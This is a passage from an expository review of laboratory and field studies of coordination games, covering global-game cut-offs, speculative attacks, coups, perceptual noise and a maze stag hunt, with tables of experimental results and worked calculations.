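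4. From the other end, a player with a signal of 18 gives the partner at most an even chance of investing, and so expects at most 9 tokens back for 18. This player stays out, and the lower limit rises in the same way until it also reaches 36.

Only one strategy survives, a cut-off strategy with a critical signal x* at which the player is indifferent. When the errors are tiny, a player at x* expects a return of x* if the partner invests and gives that an even chance:

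½ · x* = T, so x* = 2T = 36.

The unravelling resembles that of the electronic mail game, except that it starts from both ends of the range of signals and stops where the two sides meet. More precise signals do not prevent it, because they tell a player at the cut-off more about θ but not about which side of the cut-off the partner's signal is on.

Common p-belief gives the same answer. At any signal above about 18, the strongest common p-belief that the investment can pay is roughly one half, as it was at every arrival time before 9:00 in the canteen. Under the rational p-belief rule, players therefore invest when T/θ is below one half, which is when θ is above 36. Under matched p-belief, which none of the researchers below tested, half of the players would invest whether the signal was 30, 50 or 80.

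The cut-off of 36 holds only in the limit as signal errors shrink to zero. For errors with standard deviations of 1, 10 and 20, the equilibrium cut-offs are 35.31, 28.31 and 18.73, so players in this game should be more cautious when their signals are more precise. Larger errors lower the cut-off for two reasons. First, the partner is more likely to invest when θ is high, so investments that succeed return more than average, and this matters more when a signal leaves a wide range of possible states. Second, a player with a poor signal relies more on the prior mean of 50, which is well above the cost. Szkup and Trevino calculate that players who ignored the prior would have cut-offs of 35.43, 30.36 and 24.65, so the first reason explains most of the fall.

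### Speculative attacks in the laboratory

Economists took up global games partly to explain currency crises. A central bank defends an exchange rate, and traders decide whether to bet against it by selling the currency. If enough traders sell, the bank gives up and the sellers profit; otherwise, the sellers lose the cost of selling. When the state of the economy is public, attacking and not attacking can both be equilibria, which led some economists to worry that openness makes crises harder to predict. When traders instead have private information about the economy, there is only one equilibrium.

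Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared public and private information about the payoff and found only small differences in behaviour. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), gives the details. In the experiment, 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona played in groups of 15 and chose between options A and B. Option A paid a fixed sum T, either 20 or 50. Option B paid Y, a number the computer drew between 10 and 90, if at least 15(80 − Y)/Z players chose it, and nothing otherwise. With Z = 60, B needed eight players at Y = 50 but only three at Y = 70. In public sessions everyone saw Y. In private sessions each student saw a different number within 10 of Y.

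Students made ten choices in each round before getting any feedback, so the researchers could check whether a cut-off described those choices. In 92% of cases, a cut-off fit the student's choices and the student avoided any choice that was bad whatever the others did. This share rose from about 11 of 15 students in the first round to about 13 in the second.

The table compares the predicted cut-offs with the average value of Y at which B began to succeed.

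| Payoffs | Payoff-dominant | Predicted for private signals | Predicted limit for tiny errors | Observed, public | Observed, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 20, Z = 100 | 20 | 32.4 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 29.4 |
| T = 20, Z = 60 | 20 | 41.8 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| T = 50, Z = 100 | 50 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| T = 50, Z = 60 | 50 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 52.8 | 54.7 |

The theory predicted the cut-offs fairly well when the safe payoff was 20. When it was 50, students took the risk at values about 10 points lower than predicted, close to the payoff-dominant cut-off. The cut-offs still moved in the predicted direction whenever the payoffs changed. Public information did not make outcomes erratic. The gap between the values of Y at which B always failed and those at which it always succeeded averaged 2.6 points with public information and 3.7 with private.

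Students were slightly more cautious with private signals in all four rows, by about 2.5 points on average. If public information counts as the case of vanishing errors, the theory predicts a small difference in this direction at T = 50 but in the opposite direction at T = 20.

A simpler rule described the public sessions better than any equilibrium did. Under this rule, each student expects every other student to choose B independently with probability two thirds, and makes the best response. The predicted cut-offs were within two points of the observed ones in 64% of cases, compared with 36% for the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the next best predictor. However, Heinemann and colleagues chose two thirds after seeing the data, and say that this makes the comparison unfair.

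Even where the global-game prediction fits behaviour well, players may reach it without reasoning through the elimination. When all players have the same payoffs, the predicted cut-off is also the best choice for someone who thinks every possible share of risk-takers among the others is equally likely. In *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, Heinemann (2024) gave players different payoffs so that the two rules would predict different choices, and the rule based on the simple belief predicted individual choices better.

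Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, found that choices converged to the global-game equilibrium only after players gained experience, and they attribute this to learning. In a second game, chosen because learning might lead players elsewhere, some sessions had not converged after 50 rounds. The convergence in the first game is also weak evidence for the theory. As Heinemann and colleagues point out, the equilibrium strategy there also had the best worst-case payoff, so players who simply became careful after losses would have chosen it too. Cabrales and colleagues got similar results when players knew the payoffs exactly, which suggests that errors in private signals were not the main cause.

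### Cut-offs that move the wrong way

Szkup and Trevino varied the size of the errors in the investment game to test the effect of precision directly. In the main sessions, 144 students at New York University played 50 rounds each, always with the same partner. After every round they learned θ and how many of the pair had invested. Another 58 students played the same game and also reported their beliefs. The cut-offs in the table are for the last 25 rounds.

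| Standard deviation of the error | Equilibrium cut-off | Observed, choices only | Observed, choices and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Several equilibria | 22.1 | Not tested |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

In the main sessions with noisy signals, 93% of students used a cut-off, with at most a few inconsistent choices. Everyone who saw θ exactly used a cut-off, and 77% of them used the efficient value of 18.

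The cut-offs nevertheless contradict the theory in two ways. Players with precise signals took the risk more readily than those with noisy signals, although the theory predicts they should be more cautious. As the signal errors shrank, the cut-offs also moved towards 18, the payoff-dominant value, rather than towards 36. The exact ordering is less certain than the general pattern, because the cut-offs for errors of 10 and 20 did not differ significantly in the main sessions.

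Bold play does not seem to depend on pairs learning to trust each other over 50 rounds together, an explanation that would be consistent with the theory. Players with an error of 1 also had cut-offs near the efficient value when they met a new partner every round. In the main sessions, cut-offs were already about 20, 35 and 34 for the three sizes of error in the first 25 rounds.

The sessions that asked people what they expected of their partner are harder to interpret because they had only 11, 10 and 8 pairs. At an error of 10, the cut-off was 11 points lower than in the main sessions and almost equal to its equilibrium value. Being asked may have changed how people played, or the difference may come from having so few pairs.

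Helland, Iachan and colleagues, in *Information quality and regime change*, found a similar reversal in larger groups. They had 160 students in Norway play in groups of ten, with payoffs adapted from the attack game (T = 20 and Z = 60). Signals could differ from the state by up to 10 in eight groups and by up to 20 in the other eight. The theory predicts a higher cut-off with the more precise signals (41.4, against 37.8 with the less precise ones), but in the first round the average cut-off was lower with the more precise signals (37.1, against 42.8).

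With so few groups, the reversal is only suggestive (p = 0.08, one-sided), though the gap differs more clearly from the predicted one (p = 0.03). The result is still useful because the students made these choices before receiving any feedback, so they did not learn to be more cautious with noisy signals during the game.

A small change to the on-screen display produced a related shift in a two-player investment game (Rigos, 2022). With one display, players' chance of investing rose gradually with the state, and their average behaviour fitted the risk-dominant equilibrium. With the other, the chance of investing jumped at a particular state, and average behaviour was closer to the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

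### What players believed about the state and the partner

The 58 students who reported beliefs began by guessing θ from their signal. After choosing whether to invest, they estimated the probability that their partner had invested. They earned money for the accuracy of both answers.

The students read their own signals well. For signal errors of 1, 10 and 20, their guesses missed θ by 1.2, 10.4 and 19.6 points on average, compared with about 0.8, 7.8 and 14.8 for an ideal Bayesian. Their mistakes largely cancelled out, so their average guess was close to the Bayesian one, especially for the two smaller signal errors. With the largest error, they relied on the signal slightly too much, giving it a weight of 0.93 where Bayes' rule gives 0.86. Misjudging the state therefore cannot explain the reversal.

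Players' beliefs about their partner departed from the theory in the same way as their choices. With an error of 1, players thought their partner was more likely to invest than the equilibrium implies, and with an error of 20, they thought their partner was less likely to. Szkup and Trevino call these departures in beliefs "sentiments".

"Optimistic" here means compared with the equilibrium. The stated probabilities were close to how often other players actually invested at similar signals, so players with precise signals were mostly right to expect more investment than in equilibrium. But some of them must have misjudged others at some signals or chosen badly given their beliefs, because players who judge each other correctly at every signal and respond optimally would play the equilibrium.

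The mistake may be confined to a narrow range of signals. Suppose both players use the observed cut-off of 19.24 and the signal error is 1. A player whose signal is 19.24 should invest only if at least 94% sure that the partner will invest (18/19.24), but the true chance is one half. At a signal of 22, the true chance is about 97%, and the player needs to be only 82% sure. Signals within two points of the cut-off come up only about once in forty rounds, so players have few opportunities to discover the mistake. The published comparison would not show it either, because it averages beliefs over signal ranges ten points wide.

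Szkup and Trevino's model of sentiments needs only a small bias. In it, each player believes that the partner reads a signal as though it were α standard deviations of the error higher than it is. A player at the shared cut-off then gives the partner a chance of Φ(α/√2) of investing, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and for tiny errors the cut-off becomes

x* = T/Φ(α/√2).

The predicted cut-off is again 36 when α = 0, and it falls towards 18 as α grows. To produce the cut-off of 27.6 in the main sessions with an error of 1, α must be about one half, which means players would only have to think that their partner reads the signal half a point too high. For an error of 20, α must be negative.

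### Biased beliefs or shallow reasoning

Because Szkup and Trevino chose α separately for each size of error, their model was bound to match the cut-offs. The evidence for it is that reported beliefs changed from optimistic to pessimistic, as the model requires. Szkup and Trevino do not explain why precision should make people optimistic about each other, but they note that people making individual decisions similarly tend to be overconfident about easy tasks and underconfident about hard ones.

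Helland and colleagues explain the reversal with level-k reasoning instead. They assume that a level-0 player would always attack, and that each actual player either reasons at level 1 or 2 or follows the equilibrium. They also assume that players are risk-averse, and take the degree of risk aversion from earlier experiments.

| Type of player | Cut-off, errors up to 10 | Cut-off, errors up to 20 | Estimated share of players |
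|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 20.6 | 22.4 | 22% |
| Level 2 | 33.8 | 42.7 | 56% |
| Equilibrium | 52.1 | 51.7 | 22% |

Most of the reversal comes from level-2 players, who expect the others to attack at any signal above about 21. If errors are small, a level-2 player with a signal of 35 can be fairly confident that most of the others have signals above 21. If errors are large, more of the others may have much lower signals, so the level-2 player needs a higher signal to attack. The average cut-off rises from 34.8 to 40.2, even though the mix of types and the level-0 rule stay the same.

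The explanation depends heavily on its assumptions. When Helland and colleagues assumed risk-neutral players, they classed 71% as equilibrium players and the reversal disappeared. When they assumed that level-0 players attack with probability 0.8 instead of always, the reversal remained, but the estimated share at level 1 jumped from 22% to 82%. In the main estimate, players "tremble" in 94% of their choices, meaning they follow a noisy rule instead of simply making the best choice for their type. The rule still depends on each type's expected earnings, but with so much noise the data are weak evidence of how many steps of reasoning a given person takes.

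Szkup and Trevino argue that level-k reasoning cannot explain their results. If level-0 players always invest and the error is 1, the cut-offs for the first three levels are about 18, 20 and 21, so shallow reasoning can produce bold play. But with an error of 20, no level has a cut-off above the equilibrium value of 18.7, and the players' actual cut-off was about twice that value. If level-0 players never invest, the cut-offs for precise signals are far too high. If they toss a coin, a level-1 player with a precise signal invests only when θ/2 exceeds T, which is the risk-dominant rule again. To match all the cut-offs, level-0 players would have to change their rule with the precision of the signals, but level 0 should represent players too simple to make that adjustment.

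This argument does not rule out the model of Helland and colleagues, which combines shallow reasoning with risk aversion. Szkup and Trevino tried the two separately. Risk aversion alone did not explain the behavior, because players would have to be risk-averse when signals are noisy but risk-seeking when they are precise. In a combined model, shallow reasoning could make players bolder while risk aversion makes them more cautious.

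The clearest way to separate the explanations would be to have the same people play with both precise and noisy signals. Under the sentiments account, each person should become more pessimistic about the partner as the noise grows, while a level-1 player should remain almost certain that the partner will take the risk. Both experiments gave each person only one noise level, so they cannot show whether individuals change their beliefs as the noise changes.

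Examining each person's first-round beliefs would also help distinguish the two accounts. Level-k reasoning predicts distinct groups, with some people expecting their partner to invest at any signal and others expecting a switch near a particular value. The sentiments account predicts that most people's beliefs rise smoothly with the signal but are shifted up or down. The average of several distinct groups can look like a smooth curve, so the published averages fit either account.

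Two further tests could isolate other causes. To measure risk aversion, researchers could replace the partner with a lottery that has the same payoffs and stated odds. To test whether people misjudge the probabilities, researchers could pair them with a computer that invests whenever its own noisy signal exceeds an announced cut-off. Players would then not have to guess how deeply their partner reasons, so any remaining optimism would be a mistake about how the two signals are related.

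### Estimating the model on coups

Field data contain even less information about beliefs. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) fitted a global game to records of when coups were attempted and whether they succeeded. The records cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021, with an attempt in 839 country-years and a successful one in 376. Other researchers have estimated related models of runs on banks and short-term debt.

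In the model, each potential participant gains b from joining a successful coup and loses 1 from joining a failed one, so the risk threshold is p* = 1/(1 + b). A regime of strength θ falls if at least a share θ of the potential participants join. Each participant sees a private signal of θ and joins if it is low enough. With very precise signals, someone at the cut-off regards every turnout from nobody to everybody as equally likely, and so gives success a probability of 1 − θ. Setting this equal to the risk threshold gives the strongest regime that can fall:

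θ* = b/(1 + b).

If the gain from success equals the loss from failure, a coup can overthrow the regime even when this requires half of the potential participants to join. If the gain is three times the loss, that share rises to three quarters.

The aim is to distinguish how attractive a coup is from how feasible it is. Baker and colleagues estimate that higher income, faster growth, democracy and a long-lived regime all make coups less attractive. In a simulation that raises every country's democracy score by one standard deviation, the number of country-years with an attempt falls by 7%, from 398 to 370. (Missing data reduce the sample for this exercise.)

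These conclusions depend on assuming much that an experimenter could control or measure. In the model, an attempt occurs whenever b is positive, so neither the strength of the regime nor the quality of information can affect the number of attempts. When either one changes in the simulations, the number of attempts stays the same because of this assumption.

They also need a variable that affects only the strength of the regime. They use coup-proofing, the institutional arrangements governments adopt to make coups harder, and assume it does not alter what participants hope to gain. The estimates associate coup-proofing with weaker regimes, and taken literally they imply that more of it would lead to about 15% more successful coups. Baker and colleagues suggest vulnerable governments are more likely to adopt it. This is plausible, but it means the coefficient does not measure the effect of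 coup-proofing on a regime.

Researchers cannot estimate the noise in participants' signals from successes and failures alone. They also need to know how many people joined, which the records rarely include. Baker and colleagues therefore treat coups labelled conspiratorial in the data as involving less than 10% of potential participants, and those labelled popular as involving more than 90%. All 198 conspiratorial coups failed, and 71 of the 82 popular ones succeeded. In the version without country characteristics, the estimated noise is about as large as the random variation in regime strength, and small enough for the model to have one equilibrium. Stricter definitions of small and large coups generally give higher estimates of the noise.

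Finally, the model assumes that participants use the equilibrium cut-off, though Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory support for global-game predictions is limited. This assumption matters most in their simulation of better information, where the number of failed popular coups drops from three to about one and the number of successful coups rises by less than 1%. The drop in failures is based on only three events, and the rise in successes depends on how participants respond to more precise signals. In the laboratory, players responded to such signals by taking the risk more readily than the theory predicts. If potential coup participants do the same, better information could lead to more successful coups than the simulation suggests.

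## Payoffs shown to everyone but perceived with error

In the investment and attack games, the experimenters added errors to players' signals. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, propose that people also make such errors themselves, even when everyone sees the same number. If they are right, players never quite have common knowledge of the payoffs, and the single cut-off of a global game should appear even without private signals.

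### A visible number of uncertain size

Two players each decide whether to invest. A player who stays out earns θ points, a two-digit number that appears on both screens. A player who invests earns b = 63 if the partner also invests and a = 47 if not. The number that changes from round to round is therefore the safe payoff, and the risk threshold is

p* = (θ − 47)/(63 − 47).

The minimum probability of the other player investing that makes investing worthwhile rises from 0 at θ = 47 to one half at 55 and 1 at 63. If players know θ exactly, both investing and both staying out are equilibria for any θ between 47 and 63. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is to invest whenever θ is below 63, and the risk-dominant one is to invest whenever it is below 55.

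Frydman and Nunnari's model assumes that players can read a number such as "64" correctly but compare their options using an imprecise sense of its size. In 1967, the psychologists Moyer and Landauer found that people who must quickly pick the larger of two digits make more mistakes when the digits are close in value, much as they do when comparing similar weights. This suggests that the brain represents the quantity behind a numeral with some error.

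Each player perceives x = θ + error, where the error is private and has standard deviation σ. The player combines x with a prior learned from earlier rounds. If those payoffs averaged 55 with a standard deviation of σθ, the Bayesian estimate of the payoff is

55 + w(x − 55), where w = σθ²/(σθ² + σ²).

With w = 0.8, a player who perceives 65 estimates 63. The prior pulls every estimate towards 55 but never past it.

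### Why private errors leave one cut-off

Suppose both screens show 50 and one player perceives 51. For all she knows, her partner perceives 53, and if he does, he must allow that she might perceive 55. After enough steps, this reasoning reaches a hypothetical player who perceives more than 63 and would stay out whatever the partner did. The two players therefore lack common knowledge even that investing together is better than staying out. Lederman's argument about the height of the mast has the same form.

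If the errors are small, a player exactly at the cut-off believes her partner is as likely to invest as not, just as she would with signals supplied by experimenters. Her expected payoff from investing is then 55, so the risk-dominant cut-off is the only equilibrium cut-off.

This works only if the errors are small. A player who perceives numbers poorly relies more on the prior, which both players share, so large errors can leave several cut-offs possible.

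In the lecture *Cognitive Imprecision and Strategic Interaction*, Woodford (2025) argues that if each person perceives a market price slightly differently, the price is not public in the sense needed to bring back multiple equilibria, even though everyone can see it. Many economists have argued that a precise public signal, such as a market price, does bring them back. Frydman and Nunnari note that these differences in perception would explain why public information made so little difference in the attack experiments of Heinemann and colleagues.

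They also cite the sessions in which Szkup and Trevino showed players the exact state. Small perceptual errors can explain why every player in those sessions used a cut-off, but the predicted cut-off is 36, and most players used 18.

### Wider ranges and coarser perception

Perceptual errors are hard to observe, so Frydman and Nunnari needed a way to change the size of the errors. They used efficient coding, the hypothesis that the brain spreads a limited capacity over the values it expects to encounter.

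In their model, the brain places θ on an internal scale, m = ξ + ψθ, and adds a random error with a fixed standard deviation, σ_S. A steeper scale makes this error matter less, but limited capacity keeps the average of m² at or below Ω². The scale that gives the most accurate estimates is centred on the average payoff and is as steep as the limit allows, with ψ = Ω/σθ. Measured in points, the perceptual error then has a standard deviation of

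σ_S/ψ = ωσθ, where ω = σ_S/Ω.

The error is proportional to the spread of the payoffs. It is like a dial whose needle always trembles by the same angle: the wider the range the dial has to cover, the more points the tremble is worth. With a cut-off of 55, the probability of investing is

P(invest) = Φ((55 − θ)/(ωσθ)).

When ω = 0.5 and θ = 60, a player invests 31% of the time if payoffs have a standard deviation of 20, in which case the perception error has a standard deviation of 10. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 4.5, the player invests about 1% of the time. The game is the same in both cases, and the players differ only in the payoffs they have seen before.

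This prediction depends on the change in precision. If players in both groups perceived numbers equally well and differed only in their priors, the two groups would invest equally often, because the prior never moves an estimate from one side of 55 to the other.

### Three hundred rounds without feedback

In the first experiment, 300 people in the United Kingdom played 300 rounds online, with a random partner each time. They never saw what a partner had chosen or what they had earned, so they could not learn from results. The computer drew θ from a normal distribution with a mean of 55. The variance was 20 for the low-volatility group and 400 for the high-volatility group. Players were told nothing about these distributions and had to learn them from experience.

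Frydman and Nunnari excluded the first 30 rounds and any choices made in under half a second. They compared the groups on the contested values of θ, from 47 to 63.

| | Low volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of payoffs | 4.5 | 20 |
| Choices compared | 36,580 | 13,549 |
| Investing at θ = 55 (fitted line) | 58% | 62% |
| Fall in investing per extra point of θ | 6.2 percentage points | 4.0 percentage points |
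| Value of θ at which half invest (fitted line) | 56.4 | 58.1 |
| Pairs who made the same choice | 63.8% | 60.5% |

In both groups, investing declined gradually as θ rose. It declined faster in the low-volatility group, as efficient coding predicts, and pairs in that group matched more often. Both groups invested somewhat more than the theory predicts, which is that half of the players invest at θ = 55.

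The low-volatility players also had more practice, since they met contested values almost three times as often. To check whether practice explains the result, Frydman and Nunnari compared choices by players who had met exactly the same number equally often. The difference in slope remained, at 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points. This comparison does not control for practice with neighbouring numbers. The high-volatility players do not seem to have paid less attention, even though two thirds of their rounds had an obvious answer. They took longer than the low-volatility players to respond to the same number, and took longest at 55.

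The model predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. Frydman and Nunnari estimate ω at 1.057, using all values of θ. With a cut-off of 55, this implies that investing falls by about 6.8 percentage points per point of θ in the low-volatility group and 1.9 in the high-volatility group (calculated here from their formula). The actual falls were 6.2 and 4.0, so a wider range of payoffs made players less sensitive to θ, but by much less than proportional errors would imply.

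The same estimate implies a perceptual error of about 21 points for the high-volatility players. Someone shown 76 would mistake it for a number below 55 about one time in six, which is hard to believe when the number is displayed on a screen. The estimate is probably so high because the model has no other source of error, so plain mistakes are counted as misperception. Players stayed out 8.5% of the time when θ was below 47 and invested 12.8% of the time when it was above 63, although the other choice was better whatever their partner did. These mistakes look more like lapses of attention.

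The noise that best fits the data, ω = 1.057, also poses a problem for the theory, because it is too large to guarantee the single cut-off that noise was supposed to explain. At this value, the low-volatility game does not meet the condition under which Frydman and Nunnari prove that the cut-off is unique, and their equations have three solutions, at perceived values of about 42, 55 and 68. They acknowledge that large errors can produce several equilibria, and say they allowed for this conservatively when fitting the model.

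### Early and late noise

Most models of random behaviour in games place the error later in the decision. In quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, players know the payoffs exactly and correctly predict how often their partner will invest. They err only when they act, and costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. The softmax rule is one way to describe such errors. Another gives the probability of investing as

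p = Φ((47 + 16p − θ)/(√2 σ_Q)),

where σ_Q measures the noise. The same p appears on both sides because each player's expectation of the partner must be correct.

At θ = 55, p = 0.5 always solves this equation. If σ_Q is below about 4.5, there are two more solutions, one in which most players invest and one in which few do. Small late noise therefore allows several equilibria, whereas small early noise, which affects how players perceive the payoffs, leaves only one. Past payoffs also don't matter under late noise, because a player who knows today's θ exactly doesn't need a prior.

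Woodford shows that the two kinds of noise can differ even in a game with one equilibrium. Suppose many firms each want a price close to a target s, which everyone can see, and also close to the average price of the others, with weight γ on the second aim. With late noise, individual prices scatter but their average still equals s. With early noise, each firm moves its estimate of s only a fraction β of the way from the usual value to the true one, on average. It also expects the other firms to respond cautiously, so the average price moves by only

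β/(1 + (1 − β)γ)

of the change in s. For β = 0.8 and γ = 4, that is 44%. Each firm loses only a fifth of the change through misperception, and the desire to match the others turns this into a loss of more than half.

Level-k reasoning gives a third account of the investment game. If level-0 players invest with probability one half, level-1 players invest when θ is below 55, and so do players at every higher level. The model therefore predicts that investing drops suddenly at θ = 55 in both groups.

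| Model | Source of randomness | Effect of past payoffs | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual noise | Each player's perception of θ | Wider range, flatter curve | −40,269 |
| Level-k | Level-0 players, an estimated 42% | None | −40,971 |
| Quantal response | The final choice | None | −41,256 |

Each model has one free parameter, and a log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit. The perceptual model clearly fits best, but the differences are small for any single choice. Across roughly 80,000 choices, all three models assign a typical probability of about 60% to the choice a player made. The perceptual model is the only one that accounts for which group a player was in. Separate parameters for each group would improve the fit of the other two, though as Frydman and Nunnari say, neither theory gives a reason for the parameters to differ between groups.

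The different slopes are therefore good evidence for early noise, but weaker evidence that players reason about each other's perceptions. A player who perceives θ with error and expects the partner to toss a coin also invests whenever the perceived value is below 55, which produces the same curve as the equilibrium. Early noise and a single step of reasoning would explain the data equally well.

A different account of perception could also explain the data. Aridor, Azeredo da Silveira and Woodford (2024), in *Information-Constrained Coordination of Economic Behavior*, model players who learn to sort payoffs into a limited number of categories. Frydman and Nunnari assume equal precision at every payoff, whereas players in this model could in principle learn to separate values just above a cut-off from values just below it. The model still predicts that investing changes gradually with θ, and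 more gradually when payoffs vary more. A standard model of rational inattention, which subtracts from a player's payoff for each unit of information acquired, fits the data less well. It predicts that players learn only whether θ is above or below some critical value, so investing should jump at that value.

### A computer partner with a known rule

Frydman and Nunnari estimated how much of the randomness comes from perception by having 100 new people play 300 rounds against a computer, with high-volatility payoffs. They told players that the computer would invest if and only if θ was below 55. A player who perceives θ perfectly should then do the same, without having to guess what a partner thinks.

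For contested values other than 55, players broke this rule in 15.2% of choices, compared with 31.8% among the high-volatility players with human partners. Frydman and Nunnari conclude that about half of the noise in the first experiment comes from imprecise perception and attribute the rest to doubts about the partner's strategy, preferences or information.

That share depends on which choices Frydman and Nunnari count. Over all values of θ, the rates were 11.8% in the computer games and 17.7% in the human ones, so the computer games had two thirds as much noise. They warn that the figure of one half may not carry over to other settings.

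The rule of 55 also suits the computer games better than the human ones. With a human partner, investing at 58 is a mistake only if the partner is likely to stay out. If half of the players invested at every value up to 50 and the other half at every value up to 60, with no lapses, the rule would still class 28% of their choices as noise. Some of the 31.8% may therefore come from players consistently using different cut-offs. With up to 300 choices from each person, one could estimate each player's own cut-off and count departures from it.

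The errors against the computer may not be mainly perceptual either. Misperception should cause many errors next to the threshold and very few far from it. If every player had the same perceptual error, an average error rate of 15% within eight points of the threshold would mean about 39% one point away and 2% eight points away. The fitted lines give actual rates of 17–20% and 12–13%. A few players with very poor perception could flatten the pattern by erring at every distance. But the error rate across all numbers was 11.8%, which implies that players also erred about 10% of the time on numbers below 47 or above 63, and few people can have mistaken 20 or 90 for a number on the other side of 55.

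If those 10 percentage points are lapses or misunderstandings that occur at every value of θ, they should be subtracted from both rates. That leaves about 5 points with the computer and 22 with human partners, so the perceptual share is closer to one quarter than one half. This correction is rough, but it shows how much the estimate depends on treating every mistake as perceptual. Still, 78% of players made more errors close to the threshold than far from it, which suggests that perception plays some part.

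### Do players know that their partners misperceive?

In the equilibrium model, players know that their partners perceive θ with error, know that their partners know this about them, and so on. If players instead believed that everyone perceived θ exactly, they would think they had common knowledge of θ, and several equilibria would again be possible.

Frydman and Nunnari tested part of this assumption with 300 new participants. In each of 150 rounds, participants judged whether a number was larger or smaller than 55. They earned more for accuracy and less for every second they took. They then estimated their own accuracy and that of the other participants, and earned a bonus for answers within one percentage point of the truth.

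Participants expected others to make mistakes, and to make more at 54 than at 47. Those who had seen high-volatility numbers expected more mistakes at 54 than did those who had seen low-volatility numbers, although the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.048). People therefore seem to have a reasonable idea of when such judgments are hard.

It is less clear that participants use this idea when they play the investment game. The penalty for slowness encouraged hasty errors, which participants could easily expect others to make, while the investment game did not penalize slowness. Asking participants how often people make errors also suggests to them that people do. And the answers cover only what participants believe about others' errors, while the model also requires beliefs about those beliefs, and so on at every further level. A closer test would ask players, just after they choose,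 how likely it is that their partner judged the number to be above 55.

### A dot in place of a number

Goryunov and Rigos deliberately created perceptual noise in a two-player investment game by making the state the position of a dot on a screen, which people cannot judge exactly. Goryunov (2019) explains in *Discontinuous and Continuous Stochastic Choice and Coordination in the Lab* that with a visual display, experimenters don't have to talk to participants about distributions and conditional probabilities.

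In one version, players saw only the dot, so their chance of investing could change only gradually with its position. In the other, they also saw which side of a line the dot fell on, so they could switch abruptly. The comparison is based on Morris and Yang's *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, which shows that there is only one equilibrium if abrupt switching is infinitely costly, but there may be several if players can switch abruptly.

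Average play in the two displays mentioned earlier was risk-dominant with the dot alone, as the theory predicts, and bolder with the line. But Frydman and Nunnari found no sign that players with the line were following several equilibria. In an earlier version of their paper, *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (2021), they suggest that these players still made errors in working out what each choice was worth, which would again leave a single equilibrium.

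Their suggestion explains why players did not split between equilibria, but not why the line made them bolder, since small errors should have kept them at the risk-dominant cut-off. The absence of a split also does not show that only one equilibrium existed, because players who have several to choose from may all favour the one that pays most, as most of Szkup and Trevino's players did.

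## Inferring how deeply a partner reasons in a repeated stag hunt

In most of the games so far, players saw at most the results of a partner's choices. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) uses a stag hunt in which the hunters watch each other move. A player can try to infer from a partner's path both what the partner is after and how many steps of reasoning the partner takes.

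### A stag hunt in a maze

A human player and a computer each control a hunter in a grid maze with a stag and two rabbits. The rabbits never move, and a hunter who reaches one earns ten points. The stag runs away, and the hunters can catch it only by closing in together, which earns each of them twenty. Each turn, the stag moves one square, then the human, then the computer. Each hunter starts a round with fifteen points and loses one per turn. The round ends when a hunter catches a rabbit, when the two catch the stag, or after about fifteen turns.

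A hunter who catches a rabbit on the fifth turn therefore earns 20 points, while the partner keeps 10. If they catch the stag on the eighth turn, each earns 27. Suppose the hunter is choosing between these two options, and a partner who does not help with the stag will take a rabbit on the fifth turn. The risk threshold is then (20 − 10)/(27 − 10), or about 0.59. It changes during the round as the hunters get closer to either animal. The hunter can see the payoffs and everyone's positions, so is mainly uncertain about the partner.

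### Value functions of increasing order

The model gives a value to every arrangement of the hunters and the stag, namely the payoff a hunter can expect from that point on. The value of an arrangement s is the payoff there plus the average value of the arrangements that may come next:

V(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′).

Hunters choose their moves by a softmax rule. The next arrangement depends on both hunters' moves, so a hunter must assume something about the partner to calculate V. Yoshida and colleagues build these assumptions one order at a time.

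1. A first-order hunter assumes that the partner wanders at random. A random walker seldom turns up beside the stag at the right moment, so this hunter prefers the rabbits unless the partner is already close to the stag.
2. A second-order hunter assumes that the partner is first-order. Such a partner will help if both hunters are near the stag, so the stag is worth chasing from more positions.
3. A third-order hunter assumes that the partner is second-order, and so on.

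By the fourth order, the hunter goes for the stag even when the partner is far from it, and takes a detour if needed to reach the side of the stag that the partner will leave open.

This is level-k reasoning with a level-0 partner who moves at random. In the Swedish stag hunt, the same reasoning would never lead to the stag, because hare is the best reply both to a partner who chooses at random and to one who hunts hare. In the maze, even first-order hunters chase the stag from a few positions, and each further order adds positions from which the stag seems within reach. The unravelling in the investment game spread similarly, starting from the players with the highest signals.

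Yoshida and colleagues also simulated a simpler game in which both hunters move along a line of sixteen positions, with a rabbit at position 4 and a stag at position 12. Pairs of low-order hunters gathered at the rabbit, and pairs of high-order hunters gathered at the stag.

### Reading a partner's level from the moves

The best reply to a partner of order k is to play at order k + 1, so a hunter needs to estimate k. Every order assigns a probability to each possible move. After watching some moves, the hunter can apply Bayes' rule as with the bold and cautious types:

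P(k | moves) ∝ P(k) × P(first move | k) × P(second move | k) × …

Take a partner who stands between a rabbit and the stag and is equally likely to be first-order or second-order. Suppose that a first-order partner values the square on the rabbit's side one unit more than the square on the stag's side, and that a second-order partner has the opposite preference. With a softmax sensitivity of 1, the first-order partner steps towards the stag with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27, and the second-order partner with probability 0.73. The partner now takes one step towards the stag. The probability of the second order becomes

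(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

Suppose also that a first-order partner would stay with a stag hunt to the end 20% of the time and a second-order partner 90% of the time. Before the step, the hunter's chance of success with the stag was 0.55, just below the threshold of 0.59. After the step, it is about 0.71, so the stag is worth chasing. One step towards the rabbit would bring the chance back to 0.55. A step that brings the partner closer to both animals may be equally likely for a partner of either order, in which case the hunter learns nothing from it.

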